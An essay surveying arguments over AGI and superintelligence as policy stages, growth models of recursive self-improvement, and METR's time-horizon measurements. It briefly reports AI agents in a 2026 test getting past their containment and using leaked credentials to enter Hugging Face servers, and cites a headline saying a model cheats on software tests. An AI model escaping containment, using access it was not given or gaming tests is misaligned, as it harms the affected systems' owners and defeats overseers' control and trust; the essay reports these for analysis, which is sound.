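Governments that want to coordinate need a point they can all recognise. An expert panel chose AGI for this purpose, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). Others prefer ASI. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that no state benefits from a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence. A named stage also lets campaigners separate what they oppose from what they want. Johnnie Moore, who signed a call for prohibition published by the Future of Life Institute, wants AI tools that help cure diseases but no "autonomous smarter-than-human machines".

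The argument from common interest assumes that governments expect to lose control of such a system. A government that expects to keep control has a reason to build it first. The shared word "superintelligence" can also hide a disagreement. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", as Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*. He meant AI in general, while the campaigners want to ban something that does not yet exist. When Meta's chief AI officer warned that "Superintelligence is arriving", Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* explained that he was not using the word in Trump's sense.

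The third argument for stages is that laws take years to write, so governments should start before the systems arrive. *Four Phases of AGI* suggests that it may be too late to design ideal rules for the early phases, and that now is the time to plan for moderately superhuman systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios for *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to solve the problems it brings. His group wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

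Stages can be useful for preparation without an exact threshold or date, as long as they describe situations worth planning for. Sarma and colleagues compare this to military planners, who prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without waiting for experts to agree how likely it is. For example, a finance ministry could work out how it would pay for pensions if AI replaced half of all office workers, without deciding whether the AI counted as AGI.

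### Is every cut-off arbitrary?

Stages of AI progress need more precise definitions when they are used for rules than for planning. In *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) objects that there is no technical, scientific or legal definition of when a model has become superintelligent. He concludes that a ban on superintelligence would stop AI models from improving at all.

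The same objection would rule out speed limits. A car at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 50, and a limit of 48 or 52 would do just as well. But a car at 100 is much more dangerous, and drivers need to know what the law allows. Legislatures can pick a number from a reasonable range and accept that it is partly arbitrary.

However, speed limits work because drivers and police measure the same thing, whereas definitions of AGI measure different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares the "Levels of AGI" scheme, the ten-ability test of Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet's measure of learning efficiency, and concludes that they are "not three estimates of one quantity". The paper draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of "essentially contested" concepts, such as art and democracy, which both describe and evaluate. People who disagree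 about what is valuable will keep disagreeing about what counts as AGI, however much evidence they share.

The comparison therefore answers the complaint that any line is arbitrary, but lawmakers must still choose what to measure. Raus's conclusion does not follow, however, because a law can set its limit above today's systems and well below any plausible ASI. Builders similarly set a bridge's permitted load far below the weight that would break it. Such a law would also forbid some harmless systems, and a wider safety margin would forbid more of them.

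### No single moment of arrival

Uneven profiles cause a different problem. If abilities reach the human level years apart, there is no day on which AGI arrives.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Manhattan Project scientists knew they had succeeded because the bomb exploded, and it immediately changed world politics. If AGI were a comparable milestone, people should not have to argue about whether it exists. Yet when OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some commentators called it AGI and others saw only marginal improvements.

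Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, guess that people had different kinds of work in mind. They imagine a much better version of o3 with the same design. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess program and beat any human. But it could not learn a new skill from experience until its developers retrained it. It would meet some definitions of AGI and probably still fail badly at many real tasks.

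One reply is to use the minimum rule, under which AGI arrives when the last ability reaches the human level. This definition is coherent, but it may place AGI too late to be useful. Suppose AI matches people at programming in 2026, at medical diagnosis in 2030 and at learning on the job in 2035. AGI would then arrive in 2035, nine years after programmers first felt the effects, and by then the system may be far better than any human programmer.

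*Four Phases of AGI* divides progress into phases without sharp boundaries, rather than treating AGI as arriving at a single moment. Loose boundaries work for planning, but a treaty or contract needs a date on which duties begin. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for particular events, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. These are easier to recognise than AGI because each concerns one kind of work.

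### Impact depends on deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if everyone agreed on a test and a system passed it, this would be "not an actionable event", because nothing need change for businesses, governments or safety.

They argue that inventions affect the economy only when people use them. Companies must build products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments must adapt the law. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3 percent a year, and it mattered because it lasted. As machines take over some tasks, people move to others, so the "economically valuable" tasks that AGI must master keep changing.

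"AI as Normal Technology" argues for a version of the steady-state view. As part of its case, it addresses risk by separating a system's capability from its power, meaning what people let it do, much as Morris and colleagues separate performance from autonomy. An AI might be able to design medical experiments, but it cannot do a medical researcher's job if the law does not let it run them on patients. On this view, no level of capability makes loss of control unavoidable.

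They agree, however, that "strong AGI" would be different. This is AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as the best humans. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), they and three people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, agree that the world would not be normal at all if people built and deployed strong AGI within a decade. Displaced workers could no longer rely on moving to new tasks, because the AI would learn those tasks too.

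Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that a laboratory could produce strong AGI by itself. They expect it to need long practice in the real world, which would slow its development. *AI 2027* predicts that using AI to automate AI research will produce it much faster. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The deployment argument is therefore strong against weak definitions of AGI, but much of its force against demanding definitions depends on whether such systems need years of use to become that capable.

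The argument is also weaker where deployment matters least, as when an AI company uses its own system for research and does not have to wait for customers to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system would improve itself without limit, but they acknowledge that it might and want early warning if it does. They add that definitions of AGI are not based on this ability, so a system could have it without being AGI, and vice versa.

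Harm can also come before deployment. Sinha describes a 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents got past the barriers meant to contain them and used leaked credentials to enter servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had chosen to give the agents this access, which makes it harder to treat AI's power as simply a human decision. But the break-in did not depend on anyone agreeing that AGI had arrived, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor on that point.

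### Who benefits from the terms

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that the vagueness of the term "AGI" helps the people who sell the technology. In their view, companies can promise abundance, raise billions and avoid blame because nobody can say exactly what they promised. They cite Eric Schmidt, who argued that we need not worry about the emissions AI causes now because AGI would solve climate change, without saying when.

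Sinha traces the habit to 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal, largely to distinguish his project from the rival field of cybernetics. Sinha argues that such words make people compare software with minds and lead lawmakers to regulate the wrong things. Labels can also become part of a product's marketing. Microsoft has a programme called "Humanist Superintelligence", and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that the debate over AGI and superintelligence then becomes a debate about a particular product's roadmap.

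A seller's motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares a company's definition of AGI to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The standard may be technically sound, but someone independent should decide whether to adopt it and whether a product meets it. People who aren't selling AI use the terms too. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to ban superintelligence, needs the word as much as any company that wants to build it.

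### AGI as a research goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) warns researchers of six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is that researchers seem to share a goal when they mean different things by it. Another is that vague goals produce weak science, because almost any result can count as progress. A third is that seemingly technical definitions conceal choices about what society should value.

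The other traps concern how the field chooses its work. Money, luck or a popular benchmark can decide the goal. Researchers can use "generality" to put off asking which tasks a system should do and for whom. People outside a few rich companies have little say, even though AGI is supposed to serve everyone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals, chosen with help from researchers in other disciplines and from the people affected.

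They consider the reply that better definitions would solve these problems, and grant that "Levels of AGI" avoids the first trap by setting out the disagreements openly. But they doubt that careful wording can overcome what "intelligence" and "general" suggest to most people. They also think that any single goal, however well defined, leaves too little room for others.

This is a better argument against aiming for AGI than against naming it. People can define something without wanting to produce it, as meteorologists do with categories of hurricane. Someone could agree that all six traps are real and still want a term for systems that governments should prepare for or prevent. The point about popular associations does apply to stages, though, because a politician who hears "superintelligence" may not remember how it was defined.

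### Four hypotheses about policy

There are at least four hypotheses about how talk of stages could affect policy. The essays that suggest them give reasons and examples, but only experiments on people, or comparisons of similar debates with and without the terms, could show whether the words themselves make a difference.

Dividing AI progress into stages may lead lawmakers to postpone rules until AGI. If the systems that matter are still to come, rules for today's systems can seem premature or obstructive. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped motivate a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They do not show that the promises changed any votes, and members who dislike regulation had other reasons to support the moratorium. Stages could also have the opposite effect, since planners use them to argue for starting early.

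A stage may instead define what to ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk* (Miotti, September 2026), Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, proposes banning only superintelligence, which he describes as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. He writes that the proposal is "not about AI in general", which he considers vital for defence, science and the economy. He argues that slowing down would leave the danger in place. Without a separate name for the dangerous stage, it would be much harder to ask for a ban and promise continued progress in the same speech.

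Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that testing and export controls are not enough, because they treat AI as a weapon that people wield, while a superintelligence would pursue its own aims. Nobody, he writes, knows how to control such a system. He thinks a ban could be enforced because building superintelligence would require an industry that inspectors can watch. Nearly all the most advanced chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and satellites can find the data centres. Under his plan, countries would ban superintelligence at home and use sanctions, export controls and intelligence to stop others from building it. They would have to act soon, because better algorithms and chips may make a superintelligence project small enough to hide.

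The weak point in Miotti's case for banning superintelligence is that naming a stage doesn't give inspectors a way to detect it. They can estimate a country's computing power from its chips and data centres, but the same data centre can train a permitted system or a forbidden one. A working ban would need a limit below superintelligence that inspectors can check, and that limit would restrict some of the AI Miotti wants to protect. He compares the ban to nuclear agreements, but a nuclear test is much easier to recognise than a superintelligence, and India, Pakistan and North Korea still built weapons. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* rejects his premise of a sharp transition and warns that a ban could block the tools that would design vaccines against new viruses.

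Miotti's idea has still gained support. More than 70 British parliamentarians have backed a bill to ban ASI. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that debates of this kind move AI policy from technology ministries to security agencies, which are more willing to accept economic costs. If so, the label may affect who makes policy as well as what they decide.

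Dividing AI progress into stages may also turn development into a race with a finish line. Trump's remark about winning and Sexton's memo both describe AI this way. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the people running a "Manhattan Project for AGI" could not know when it had succeeded or how much more to spend. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, a gap that matters little if AI takes decades to spread.

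The advantage of being ahead in AI depends on how capability grows. If two countries double their capability every six months and one is six months ahead, the leader always has twice the capability of the other. Under linear growth, the leader's relative advantage shrinks every year. Someone who expects exponential growth may therefore want to race even without a finish line, so the hypothesis that stages encourage racing needs evidence that they intensify ordinary rivalry.

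Finally, dividing AI progress into stages may draw attention away from present harms. Hanna and Bender complain that people who focus on AGI neglect the "here and now", and Sinha thinks that alarm over rogue minds misdirects public concern. But attention to one problem doesn't always draw attention away from another. *Four Phases of AGI* lists bias and fraud among the risks of its first phase, and some policies address both present and future harms. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, who disagree about almost everything after the next few years, all support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

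## What the exponential and steady-state views assume

How AI capability grows affects whether a six-month lead matters and how long governments have to prepare. Growth models can show what each side has to assume to reach its forecast, but not which assumptions are true.

### One series, several forecasts

Suppose some measure of AI capability stands at 1 today and at 4 a year from now. All three of these formulas fit:

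Linear: y(t) = y₀ + at

Exponential: y(t) = y₀ × gᵗ

Logistic: y(t) = L / (1 + ((L − y₀) / y₀) × e^(−kt))

Here y₀ is the starting value and *t* is time in years. In this series *a* is 3, and *g* is 4, which gives a doubling time of six months. The logistic formula, the usual one for an S-curve, has a ceiling *L* and a speed *k*. Two observations determine *a* and *g* but not *L*, because for any ceiling above 4, some value of *k* makes the curve pass through both points.

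| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 16 | 8.0 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 10 | 64 | 9.6 | 41.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 1,024 | 10.0 | 92.3 |

After three years, the linear reading gives 10 and the exponential one 64. The logistic curve can give anything between 4 and 64, depending on the ceiling, and with a ceiling of 10 it gives less than the straight line. A third observation may not distinguish the curves, because a value near 8 in the second year would fit both the line and the low ceiling, and a value near 15 would fit both the exponential and a high ceiling. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the ceiling from something other than the curve, such as the supply of chips, data or money.

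### Two sources of confusion

Exponential growth in inputs can produce linear growth in outputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index rises roughly with the logarithm of the computing power, or compute, used to train a model. It gains about 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm, so quadrupling the compute adds 6.5 × ln 4, or about 9 points. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it quadruples every year for five years, it ends up 1,024 times higher, while the extra compute adds the same 9 points to the index each year.

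The choice of scale can also change the shape of the curve. For their calculations, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as *e* raised to the power of the index. This turns the straight line into an exponential that multiplies by about 8,000 a year, although the AI systems are the same. "Linear" and "exponential" mean more when the quantity has natural units, such as hours of work or dollars.

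The word "steady" causes a second confusion, because economists use it for exponential growth. In growth theory, an economy is in a steady state, or on a balanced growth path, when its main quantities grow at constant percentage rates. These rates are usually low. An economy that grows 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years and is about seven times as large after a century. But balanced growth can also be very fast. Cunningham and colleagues treat past progress in AI algorithms as approximately balanced, even though they use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. An economist who predicts steady growth and an engineer who predicts exponential growth may be using the same equation with different rates. The steady-state view of AI is less precise than either prediction, since people who hold it expect only that work and daily life will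 keep changing at about the present pace.

### The case for compounding

Good made the classic feedback argument. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so his ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

Good's argument gives a reason to think that each machine could improve on the last, but it doesn't show by how much. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 50 percent better, the second designs one that is 25 percent better, the third 12.5 percent, and so on. Capability keeps rising but never reaches 2.4 times its starting level. If every gain is 50 percent instead, ten generations multiply capability by about 58. Good's argument therefore needs a further premise, that machines get better at finding improvements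 at least as fast as improvements get harder to find.

The scenario *AI 2027* relies on a similar feedback loop, but its growth rate rises sharply partway through. Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors explain why in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written with Narayanan and Kapoor. They expect AI to speed up AI research only moderately while people still do part of it, because each time AI takes over one step, another step holds up the rest. Once AI does all of the research, no human step slows it, and they expect progress to accelerate dramatically. Moderate progress today is therefore compatible with *AI 2027*, and also with a future in which the acceleration never comes. By late 2025 the three had pushed back their median dates for strong AGI by two to four years, but they still expected the same mechanism.

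AI companies can already point to the early part of this process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* recounts how the company's staff first wrote code themselves, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and later used agents that could write entire files. This is good evidence that AI contributes to AI research, but weaker evidence of compounding, because computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades without setting off an explosion.

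The phrase "recursive self-improvement" blurs this difference, because the claim that it has begun may be modest or extraordinary depending on what the speaker means. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, two of Cunningham's co-authors describe at least three uses of the phrase: any feedback from AI to AI research, feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and research that runs without people.

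### The case for steady change

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, is mainly about AI's effects, which they expect to be gradual even if capability continues to advance rapidly. They were puzzled when interest in their thesis rose after GPT-5 disappointed many people, since one product release is little evidence either way. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough would not count against the thesis, which makes it hard to test by measuring capability alone. They accept, however, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

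In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from a new method to its effects on society into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters then try it out, for instance by creating simple apps, and finally people and organisations adapt to it. Each stage has its own speed limit. If the four stages take one, two, five and ten years, and AI makes invention instantaneous, the whole process takes 17 years instead of 18.

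Better AI does not automatically shorten the later stages, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, disputes these speed limits. Its case is strongest if advanced AI can do much of the adapting itself, by redesigning a company's work and training its staff, and weaker where a law, a licence or a union agreement has to change first.

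History also gives some support to the slower view. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024) argues that new technologies start out suited to only a few uses. They have to become more powerful, efficient and reliable, and then people have to redesign entire systems around them. The essay supports the economist Tyler Cowen's view that AI will bring large gains in productivity, but later than most people in AI expect. Executives seem to expect something similar. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, they predicted on average that AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent in three years. But steam engines and electric motors did not do research on how to improve themselves, so the comparison assumes part of what the other side disputes.

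### When feedback accelerates and when it fades

Cunningham and colleagues turn Good's missing premise into a condition that researchers could, in principle, check. Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises when developers need less compute to reach a given capability. Ȧ is the speed at which *A* improves, and *C* is AI capability. The model links these quantities with elasticities, ε, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent.

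There are two loops. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps researchers find better algorithms. The total strength of the feedback is

ℰ = ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A)

Suppose the first loop has a strength of 0.3, and a 1 percent gain in efficiency makes AI 1 percent more capable. If that speeds up discovery by 0.5 percent, the total strength is 0.8. If it speeds up discovery by 0.9 percent, the total is 1.2. With the number of researchers and the amount of compute held fixed, growth gradually slows in the first case and accelerates in the second.

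The series that goes from 1 to 4 in a year shows how much depends on the total. The table assumes that ℰ stays constant.

| Total elasticity | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 | Linear |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 | 16 | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | Exponential |
| 2 | 4 | – | – | Infinite after 16 months |

Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the last kind of growth, in which capability goes to infinity in a finite time. No real system can do that, so the elasticity would have to fall at some point, but capability could grow a great deal before then. They describe growth with a total below 1 as "fizzling out", which sounds more final than it is, since at 0.5 the series still gains 3, then 5, then 7.

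Growth is exponential only if the total is exactly 1, which would be quite a coincidence. A simpler explanation for the past exponential trends in AI is that the inputs grew exponentially too. Training compute did, and the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Anyone who extends these trends for another decade therefore assumes either that companies can keep multiplying their spending or that AI feedback will drive growth when they cannot. Basil Halperin, one of Cunningham's co-authors, describes the danger as running out of GDP.

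A year of fast or slow progress does not settle the argument, because speed alone does not show whether feedback is strong. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, as in the study of epidemics. An outbreak grows on its own if each case causes more than one new case, however many people are ill today. In AI research, the corresponding number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. More productive researchers can speed up progress without changing this number, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

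### A first estimate

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate where AI stands. They rearrange the condition so that the product of three factors must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which they estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They set it at 1 because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of better algorithms on capability, for which they use the slope of 6.5 from the capability index. The third, the extra research effort that each index point provides, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

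Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one index point apart. The condition would hold only if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. When Anthropic released a coding agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the product of the three factors is about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the product even lower.

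But small changes to the inputs can reverse this result. The 9 percent is an average, and the benefit per point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the benefit would be about 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and even the average gain exceeds it. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. The calibration, which METR's note calls "very loose", is more useful for showing which numbers matter than for deciding whether AI has passed the threshold.

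### Bottlenecks, and progress that stays in the laboratory

Even feedback that starts above the threshold may not stay there. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use one unit of compute, and AI can improve only the second. If AI cuts the compute for that step to a tenth, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1. If it cuts it to zero, the total is still 1, so overall efficiency can never more than double. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of research it is good at, and then progress slows until the other parts improve.

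People could limit the pace of progress if AI can run experiments but lacks the judgement to choose them. Compute could also be a limit. By one estimate, experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs used only 10 percent. Even a million AI researchers would not help much if they had to wait for the same chips. Data could run short as well, and some better algorithms may help only in larger models, so progress could stall if training compute stops growing. According to METR's note, none of the evidence for these limits is overwhelming, and a long, rapid acceleration remains possible.

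AI research could also accelerate with little effect on the economy. The feedback loop only requires AI to be good at improving algorithms, which it could do without being able to run a hospital. Progress may be fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics, and slower where success is harder to judge. In that case, *AI 2027* could be right about the laboratories for some years while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy.

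The two could not stay separate forever, because AI companies need money to buy chips. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes AI more capable. This economic loop adds to the feedback and could push it past the threshold, but it can run only as fast as customers adopt AI or investors are willing to pay in advance. Politics can slow it further. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition in the United States got at least 20 data centre projects cancelled.

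### What each view recommends

Expectations about growth do not lead to a single policy. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts experts by what they expect from advanced AI. The dominance doctrine holds that the first country or company to build ASI could overpower all others. Its supporters want the United States and its allies to stay ahead, and perhaps then to press other countries to give up building ASI. The extinction doctrine holds that nobody could control ASI, so its supporters want to pause or stop ASI development. The replacement doctrine expects AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the economic or political order. Its supporters focus more on competitiveness and jobs, and some propose a basic income or a shift of taxes from labour to capital.

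The first two doctrines both expect AI that does AI research to bring rapid acceleration. They differ over whether people can stay in control, which is why one favors racing and the other a ban. The third, replacement, usually goes with slower progress. But Amadori and colleagues also place essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, under replacement, although both men predict dramatic progress within a few years. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts fit more than one doctrine. The labels also come from one side of the argument, as two of the four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns to ban superintelligence.

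The dominance doctrine assumes faster-than-exponential growth, because exponential growth only preserves a relative lead. A six-month lead widens only if the total elasticity is above 1. If the total is 2 and capability rises from 1 to 4 in a year, the leader has 1.6 times the follower's capability after six months and 2.5 times after a year. If the total is 0.5, the leader's advantage shrinks from 1.8 times after one year to 1.3 times after three. A government that plans to race for a decisive lead is therefore assuming strong feedback.

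Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning institutions that can react quickly to harms nobody predicted. They worry less about how fast companies develop AI because they think people have many chances to shape its effects during deployment. They call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. Some of the limits that keep change slow in their account are rules that people choose to keep, so a government that dropped those rules because it expected slow change would remove one of its reasons for expecting it.

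The two camps also disagree about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI even if nobody solves alignment, the problem of making AI act in line with human values. Kokotajlo and his co-authors agree for weaker systems, but expect control without alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Anthropic similarly says that systems able to build their own successors would make it much more important to secure and monitor AI.

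### Where the two camps agree

In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The joint essay in Asterisk came out of that attempt. Both sides thought that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that in 2029 it might still fail at something as ordinary as booking a flight to Paris. A record score or a failure at a simple task therefore does little to show which side is right.

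The two sides also share several policy positions. Both consider alignment unsolved and oppose giving today's AI autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, partly because people learn its strengths and weaknesses by using it. They also think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, though only one side expects an explosion. Both want AI companies to tell the public about capability trends and safety incidents.

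Some of the most useful information would be ordinary company figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no data on what share of company research budgets goes to running AI researchers.

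## What measurements of AI systems show about the growth curve

Growth models need data from real systems, and most arguments about that data start with a chart of METR's estimates of how long a task each new AI model can complete. Measurements like these can show how fast a chosen quantity has grown and how certain that rate is, but not whether the quantity is the one that matters or whether it will keep growing.

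### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each task six times with an AI agent, which is a model with software that lets it use tools and work in many steps. The agent succeeds less often as tasks get longer, so METR can fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

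The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply *P* falls as *t* increases. If *h* is 16 hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds at half of 16-hour tasks, 80 percent of 4-hour tasks and 99 percent of 10-minute tasks.

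The horizon therefore depends heavily on the success rate chosen, and Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50 percent a low bar. In the example, the horizon would be about a hundred times shorter for an employer who needs 99 percent reliability. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. The success rate matters less for how fast the horizon grows, since the 50 and 80 percent horizons have followed very similar trends.

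A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. METR's human testers come to each task without background, like a new hire, so an agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours. Success near the horizon also varies by task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

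### The series and its doubling time

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release. The last row is METR's later figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | Confidence interval |
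|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

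On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from following noisy data too closely. The January values predate the correction, so they are not strictly comparable with Lee's April figure.

The doubling time depends on the start date. METR's January release gives 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These correspond to growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. The estimates with later start dates are based on fewer models. The result also depends on the tasks, as METR's older suite gave 165 days since 2023 rather than 131. With data to April 2026, Poleg lists 188 days for the whole series and 129 since 2023, so newer models had barely changed the longer trends.

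The human times are also uncertain. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that no person completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the dates at which AI systems reach given horizons but does not change the growth rate. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts those dates by about five months. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

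### A straight line against an exponential

Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed about 2.4 months later. Anyone could have used the first two results to predict the third.

On a linear fit, the horizon grows by 260 minutes in nine months, or about 29 minutes a month. Another 2.4 months would add 69 minutes and bring it to 389 minutes, or 6.5 hours. On an exponential fit, the horizon multiplies by 5.3 in nine months, doubling in a little under four months. Another 2.4 months would multiply it by 1.56 and bring it to 500 minutes, or 8.3 hours. METR's figure was about 12 hours, higher than both predictions.

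The 12-hour result seems to favor exponential growth, or something faster, but its interval of 5 to 66 hours includes both predictions. The correction adds further doubt, because if it lowered both starting values by a fifth, the predictions would fall to 5.2 and 6.7 hours, and the result would look even more like an acceleration. One noisy result cannot settle the matter. Lee recounts that David Rein of METR insisted that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

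A longer run of data distinguishes linear from exponential growth much more clearly. A straight line from GPT-4 through Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a time horizon of 82 minutes by November 2025, while an exponential gives about 178. METR measured 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval that starts at 170. Even the bottom of that interval is about twice the straight-line figure, while the exponential figure falls just inside the interval. METR's fits to models from 2019 to March 2025 also favour an exponential over a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. METR sees no sign of the slowdown that an S-curve would eventually bring, but growth could still level off above the range of the data.

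### Where the chart stops working

Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it could say only that the model's horizon was 16 hours or more, and it warned that values above that are unreliable. METR had also measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and had estimated the times for the rest.

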